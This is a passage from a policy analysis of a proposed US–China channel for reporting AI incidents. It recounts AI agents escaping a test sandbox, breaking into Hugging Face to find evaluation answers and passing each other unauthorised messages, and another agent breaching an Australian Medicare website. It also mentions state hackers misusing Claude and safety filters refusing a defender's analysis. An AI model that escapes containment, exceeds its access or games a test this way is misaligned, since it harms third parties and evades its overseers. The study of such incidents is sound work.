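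Americans also fear giving away information. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society says people in Washington can easily read this as pressure for access to American technology. An accident notice would probably raise the same problem. To judge the danger, a Chinese engineer could reasonably ask which American model was involved, how it was trained and what it did, but a rival company would ask the same questions.

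Beijing complains that the United States wants to cooperate on risk while holding China back. On the day of the new chip restrictions, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about a US agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups in AI, China News Service reported. She didn't criticise the dialogue. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the chip restrictions among the things that would test the two countries' fragile détente. On the evidence so far, Chinese officials resent the restrictions but have not used them as a reason to refuse talks.

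The more specific disagreement is over whether notices should be voluntary. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account on what the November talks should cover, calls for the two governments to set firm rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens when one side fails to report. It argues that without notifications, there will be no record of cases from which to learn how such risks develop. It also calls for other countries to have a voice, whereas IAPS would start with only the United States and China.

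This is a good argument, and American supporters of a voluntary channel ought to take it more seriously. The loose wording of the 2015 agreement let each government do very little without breaking its word. But a strict duty would probably burden the United States more for now, if its companies have the most capable models and therefore the most serious accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies had eight reportable incidents in a year and Chinese companies had two, so that Beijing received eight notices and Washington received two. The United States might still be better off, because a timely warning about either Chinese incident could be very valuable, but an administration would struggle to defend the exchange in Congress.

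A duty to report AI incidents would also be hard to verify, because a country can't punish a failure to report an incident it never heard about. To enforce the duty, each government would have to look inside the other's AI companies, which raises the trade-off between openness and security in Coe and Vaynman's model. A modest compromise would be to set a standard form for notices and a deadline for replies, while leaving each government free to decide whether to send a notice.

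### Whose job is it?

Asia Society raises a different objection, that both leaders could want the channel to work and still have nobody able to run it. Governing advanced AI takes technical evaluation, national-security judgment, knowledge of industry, diplomacy and political authority, and in both countries these are spread across different offices. The people who understand the models are usually not the people who can give orders. Asia Society calls this the "expertise–authority gap".

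Most of the American expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading companies. Its position is precarious. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China has no equivalent agency. Its nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, and only some of its members test models.

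The table sets out the most likely hosts, using the assessments of Asia Society and, for the State Department, Karson and Koh.

| Possible host | What it would bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The most expertise in testing advanced models, and contacts at the companies | Power over the companies, and secure political backing |
| US State Department | Experience of exchanging nuclear notices with Moscow | Technical depth |
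| US Treasury | Bessent's access to Trump, and the lead in the talks so far | Staff, and much history with AI |
| National Security Agency | Technical skill and political weight | Distance from spying |
| China's Foreign Ministry | Responsibility for AI diplomacy | Technical skill, and the rank to direct other agencies |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Authority over AI services, and a short route to the top leaders | A specialised evaluator of the most advanced models |

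Karson and Koh would pair these offices. The State Department would lead for the United States, with CAISI's support. For China, the Foreign Ministry would either work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, or let it lead. But the negotiations have gone through Bessent and He Lifeng, who also handle tariffs. That gave the channel proposal a quick route to both presidents, but it may also leave the channel vulnerable to the next trade dispute, much as the cyber talks suffered in 2017 when the two governments combined them with talks on deportations and drugs.

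The Geneva meeting shows how hard it is to match officials by expertise, and accounts differ on what expertise they had. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society blames generalists on both sides. The leading Americans were a White House technology official and a State Department envoy for emerging technology, who could be described as either technical experts or generalists.

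Asia Society is probably right about the AI dialogue, which can't settle what counts as a dangerous model unless some participants can test one and some can make commitments for their governments. Its argument is less convincing for a simple alert. The staff who pass nuclear notices between Washington and Moscow need a secure line, a standard form and permission to send it, but they don't need to know how to build a missile. The cyber dialogue also shows the risk of attributing too much to a lack of capacity. It lapsed even though its members included the FBI and the Chinese police, who knew the subject and had authority to act on it.

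An office that only relays messages would need to pass them quickly to people who understand them, and in both countries some of those people work closely with intelligence services. The NSA has a leading claim to assess new American models, and Asia Society expects it to insist on a major role. The Cyberspace Administration of China works with the national CERT, which shares its database of software flaws with an office of the Ministry of State Security. A warning could therefore reach the intelligence services even if civilians, rather than soldiers, ran the channel.

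## Do AI incidents raise the same problems?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer by itself, for example by running programs or logging in to websites. Two months later, Trump and Xi agreed to the AI incident channel, which is meant for roughly this kind of event. The companies and outside investigators have published enough about the break-in to work out how the two governments might have handled it if the victim had been Chinese.

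### An intrusion nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and was running them in an isolated test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, after leaving each other messages that OpenAI had not authorised.

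Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack and that the company had told law enforcement. The company did not know whose model had been used. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or one that anyone can download.

OpenAI, too, was unaware at first that its own models had carried out the attack. It noticed only well after the victim had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI, according to Paganini's (2026) summary of a Reuters investigation. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and the first signs inside OpenAI to the weekend of 18–19 July. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

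### If the victim had been Chinese

Suppose the agents had instead looked for the answers at a company in Hangzhou, and everything else had happened on the same dates.

| July 2026 | What Beijing would have known | What Washington would have known |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13: the agents attack | Nothing, until the company noticed | Nothing |
| 13–17: the company has stopped the attack | That an AI system had broken in, but not whose | Nothing, unless Beijing or the company told it |
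| 18–20: OpenAI finds signs of an escape | The same as before | Whatever OpenAI chose to report |
| 21: OpenAI announces what happened | That an American company blamed its own test | The same, and perhaps more from OpenAI |

If the victim had been a company in Hangzhou, it would have called the Chinese police, and the FBI would probably have lost its early warning. Beijing would have known more than Washington for most of this period, even though the AI agents were American. OpenAI might also have taken much longer to find out. Its staff saw the signs only after Hugging Face had made the incident public, and a Chinese company might have kept quiet.

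Chinese investigators would have spent at least five days trying to explain an attack that involved more than 17,000 automated actions, stolen passwords and a previously unknown software flaw. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to imagine that a foreign state had done the same to an American company. "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage," he replied, adding that he expected an indictment or sanctions to follow. Beijing has accused the NSA before while publishing much less evidence than this, so it would probably have suspected the agency again.

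Some of the evidence pointed to an accident. Forlini reports that the agents ran every potentially destructive command as a simulation, and they were looking for the answers to an OpenAI test, which spies would have little use for. But investigators in Hangzhou might not have recognised what the agents were looking for. If the agents had ended up in a hospital's network instead of an AI company's, investigators could not have inferred their purpose from the target.

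OpenAI had the records that could settle attribution, which showed what test it was running and what it had told the models to do. In ordinary hacking cases, investigators usually struggle to establish who gave the orders, but here the developer had the instructions in writing. AI accidents should therefore be easier to attribute than most hacking, once the developer checks its records.

However, the developer then has to convince a rival government, and the best proof is in records it would be very reluctant to hand over, such as those showing an unreleased model's reasoning. Even the American researchers whom OpenAI let in had to agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated, according to Mission Local, and their review covered only 18 days. A Chinese official could reasonably find an investigation on those terms unconvincing.

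"It was a test that got loose" is also an obvious cover story. The NSA could use it the next time China catches it in a Chinese network, and China's Ministry of State Security could use it if caught in an American one. OpenAI's account is more believable because admitting the accident has hurt the company. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, asking a court to change how it operates and to take the profits from practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An intelligence agency would not choose a cover story that got its partner sued. But the lawsuit came almost four months later, so in July Beijing would have had only OpenAI's word.

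Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns about this confusion in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. One side, Xiao argues, could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Retaliation seems unlikely for an intrusion as small as this one, and a public accusation is the more realistic danger. The worry makes more sense for an agent that turned off part of a city's electricity, because the affected government might have only hours to decide what the outage meant.

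With a working channel, Beijing could have asked on 14 July whether an American company had lost control of an agent, and Washington could have replied on 19 July that one probably had. The question would have come close to an accusation, but an American official could have answered it without exposing a spy. However, nobody at OpenAI knew the answer on 14 July.

### When somebody does give the orders

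Anthropic reported a very different case in November 2025. Hackers had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Beijing responded, as it usually does, that China opposes hacking.

Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked Claude to do, so it saw more of the operation than most hacking victims do. But it published little that would let an outsider check the link to the Chinese state, so the United States and China returned to their old argument over attribution. Telling Beijing privately would also have been an accusation, and it might have warned the hackers that Anthropic was watching their accounts.

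The comparison with hacking holds when people direct the model but is much weaker when the model acts alone. In the first few days, it may be unclear which has happened. Hugging Face described an "attacker" in its July disclosure because it had no reason to doubt there was one.

Freely downloadable models make it harder to share information about AI incidents. Anthropic has a record when a customer uses Claude through its servers, but a developer has no such record when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machines. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way. If the US government asked whether a Chinese model had attacked an American hospital, the developer might honestly not know, whereas an American developer would more often have records to check.

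Bessent's solution in May was to focus on keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets this as a way to move the talks from direct rivalry to a threat both governments could agree on. This focus makes diplomacy easier, but an official deciding whether to send an alert would first have to know that the culprit was a criminal.

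### What a notice can safely contain

Governments keep quiet about hacking mainly to protect their spies. That reason doesn't apply when a government learns of an AI accident from one of its own companies. In the earlier hypothetical about power-station software, having no spies to protect was enough to make sharing worthwhile. But sharing details of an AI incident risks revealing how the model works and what it can do.

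Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare the risks of working with a rival in four areas of AI safety. They conclude that research on shared protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI may be suitable for cooperation. Evaluations are riskier because testing whether a model can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon involves national-security information that could leak to the other side. The paper is about planned research, where officials have months to decide what to leave out, while someone drafting an incident alert may have only an afternoon.

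The same reasoning gives a rough division of incidents. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

| Detail | Safe to give a rival? |
|---|---|
| That an incident happened, and when | Usually, though it may reveal that an unreleased model exists |
| Which organisations or systems it affected | Usually, after they have closed the hole |
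| How to contain it, such as passwords to change or a patch to install | Yes, once any patch is ready |
| How the model got around its safeguards | No, because others could repeat it |
| A full record of what the model did and how it reasoned | No, because it shows what the model can do and could help to train another |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Rarely |
| The weights | No, and nobody needs them to respond |

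The details that are safe to share can be useful by themselves. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check recent activity on their accounts five days before anybody announced whose agents were behind the breach, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. California's law on advanced AI also requires only a short list of details in a company's incident report, including the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). American and Chinese officials could adopt most of that list as a standard form now.

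A short notice can also be too short. In its first announcement OpenAI mentioned an unnamed model "even more capable" than its newest public one, which rivals would certainly have noticed. But it didn't explain what that model was, and a government trying to judge the danger would want to know whether the company had turned it off. (It had, Forlini reports, but the company said so only a week later.)

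Suppose a runaway American AI agent is operating from rented computers in China and attacking companies in both countries. A short notice would let Chinese police stop enough of the attacks to save the United States $30 million. Sending the full record as well would raise the savings to $50 million, but with a 10% chance of giving a Chinese developer knowledge worth $400 million, an expected loss of $40 million. The full record would therefore be worth only $10 million on balance, compared with $30 million for the short notice. On these invented figures, Washington should send the short notice, and add the full record only if it thinks the chance of misuse is below 5%.

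American supporters of sharing have mostly asked for no more than this. In May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) endorsed a proposal by Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, for "sharing limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents". It points out that Washington and Moscow worked together on ways to verify arms agreements during the Cold War. That precedent supports the proposal but makes sharing look easier than it is, since those exchanges followed long negotiations over exactly what each side would show.

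### The quarrel over copied models

American officials' fear that Chinese companies will misuse technical details comes from *distillation*, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs.

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI and Anthropic had already complained about Chinese firms, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that the firms had taken billions of tokens,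 the fragments of words that models read and write, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They said the firms had disguised where the requests came from and had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness.

China called the accusation "groundless", according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Bessent still proposed the alert system twelve days after the advisory.

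This is only partly commercial espionage. The 2015 agreement forbade each government to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking for trade secrets. Asking a model questions through an account that breaks its terms of use is very different from breaking into a server, and a government may know about the activity without supporting it. The advisory could therefore be entirely right without showing a breach of the 2015 agreement.

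The dispute still matters for incident notices, because the agencies said that some Chinese firms try to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, and a full record of an AI incident contains that reasoning. An American company asked to give Beijing the record of a successful break-in would worry about teaching a competitor how to carry one out. That worry justifies leaving the record out of a notice, but not withholding the notice altogether.

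Chinese officials have suspicions too. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The report was an accusation against an American company, as well as a useful warning about an AI system if there was a backdoor. Fudan University notes that the White House memorandum on distillation urged American government agencies and AI companies to share more intelligence with each other. Chinese officials may therefore find it harder to believe that a notice based on an American company's records has nothing to do with the NSA.

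Meanwhile, Hugging Face used a model from Z.ai, one of the six accused firms, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. The American models it tried first had refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Xiao cites this as evidence that international cooperation is valuable. That overstates what the case shows, because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines and neither government was involved. The case better supports having a downloadable model ready before an emergency.

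### Would either government know?

The channel works only if Washington and Beijing find out about serious incidents in time to report them. Australia's experience makes this doubtful. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It took some non-public data, although the government said the agent had not seen anyone's personal information. Australia, a close American ally, did not learn of the break-in until September.

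Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had first dated the breach to 18 July. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of old test runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the agency responsible. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

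The delay totalled 92 days, and Australian officials were responsible for only the last nine. Even a perfect hotline between the two governments would have saved few of the other 83, because Washington would have had nothing to report until OpenAI noticed the breach and decided to tell someone. Australia's security agencies also missed it. Albanese complained that the company took "way too long", and AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that an inquiry would consider criminal charges. The Australian government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September. Beijing would probably want a briefing at least as detailed, but an American company would be much less willing to provide it.

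More cases came out during the summer. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into three outside organisations, and Meta later reported incidents too. OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May, but this became public only when Reuters reported it. KQED observed in July that no Chinese developer had disclosed such an escape, which may mean that none had happened or that nobody had announced one.

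Laws that require companies to report incidents could shorten these delays, and both countries have some. The main ones work as follows.

| Rule | Who reports, and what | Deadline | Would it cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, mainly if someone is hurt or there is a catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No |
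| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models, for similar incidents | 72 hours | Probably not, if nobody is hurt |
| China's network incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Organisations that run networks, for serious security incidents | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Yes, if the victim is in China and the damage is large enough |

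California's SB 53 was the first of these laws, and it did not cover the most famous case so far, the Hugging Face hack. At a hearing in August, a state official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law covers some deceptive behaviour by a model even if no one is hurt, but not during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. OpenAI has asked the state to make companies monitor models in training and testing for break-ins at other organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53's first year, also says that California still has to make sure it hears enough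 about serious incidents.

New York's deadline is much shorter, but the state will keep the reports out of its public records, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That may make companies more candid. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a similar law passed in Illinois. None of these states conducts diplomacy with China, however, so a report to California would still have to reach the federal government before anyone could share it through the channel.

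China's rules are stricter and require faster reporting. When a critical infrastructure operator reports a major incident, the department that receives the report has 30 minutes to tell the national authorities, according to Mayer Brown. But the rules cover only incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of one million people's data or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), Inside Privacy reports. They also appear to apply only to incidents inside China.

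This leaves a gap in both countries' reporting rules. If an American AI agent broke into a large Chinese company, Beijing might hear from the victim within hours, but no American state law would require the developer to tell anyone. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American company, the Chinese rules might not require a report, because the damage was abroad. Each government would most need to tell the other about incidents that its own companies caused in the other's country, but neither country's rules ensure that its government learns of them.

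A company can still volunteer the information. OpenAI, for example, told reporters that it had been in touch with law enforcement about Hugging Face. But volunteering looks less attractive after a lawsuit, and a company might be even more cautious if it knew its report would be passed on to Beijing.

### A shared fear of losing control

The best argument that AI will be different is that both governments fear an AI system escaping its developer's control. Such a system could harm either country, whereas neither government expects its own hackers to attack it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't need to trust each other before setting up an alert system, because it rests on "shared vulnerabilities". A think tank close to the Chinese government warned in May that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to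 the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The fear seems genuine on both sides, and it gives each government a self-interested reason to notify the other. If an American AI system were running out of control on Chinese computers, the United States would want Chinese engineers to stop it.

The United States and China already have a common enemy in ransomware gangs, which extort money from companies in both countries. American and Chinese officials have had ten years to build a routine for warning each other about these gangs, but they have produced only a few joint cases and a hotline with no known use in an emergency. A shared danger makes cooperation worthwhile, but officials still have to worry about what the other side will do with the information they share.

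The known incidents of 2026 also look like hacking. AI agents got into Hugging Face, the Medicare website and Anthropic's three outside organisations without permission. The victims called their security teams and the police, who also handle intrusions by the Ministry of State Security and the NSA. A Chinese official reading an American notice about such a case would see an American system inside somebody's network, which is also what an NSA operation looks like.

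The fear of losing control of AI also competes with the fear of losing the AI race. Lim and Kok report that Amodei called for a slowdown on safety grounds in September, but said in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger. In China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on safety incidents only if they are reciprocal, and says China would not accept "being folded passively into" American rules for assessing risk.

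None of the incidents so far has really tested the fear the two countries share. Hugging Face removed the agents on its own, and the break-in at the Medicare website seems to have ended after about an hour, long before anyone noticed it. The United States didn't need another government's help to stop either one. But if an agent copied itself onto rented computers in several countries, including China, and its developer could not switch it off, the United States would have to ask the Chinese police to shut down particular servers and explain how it had identified them.
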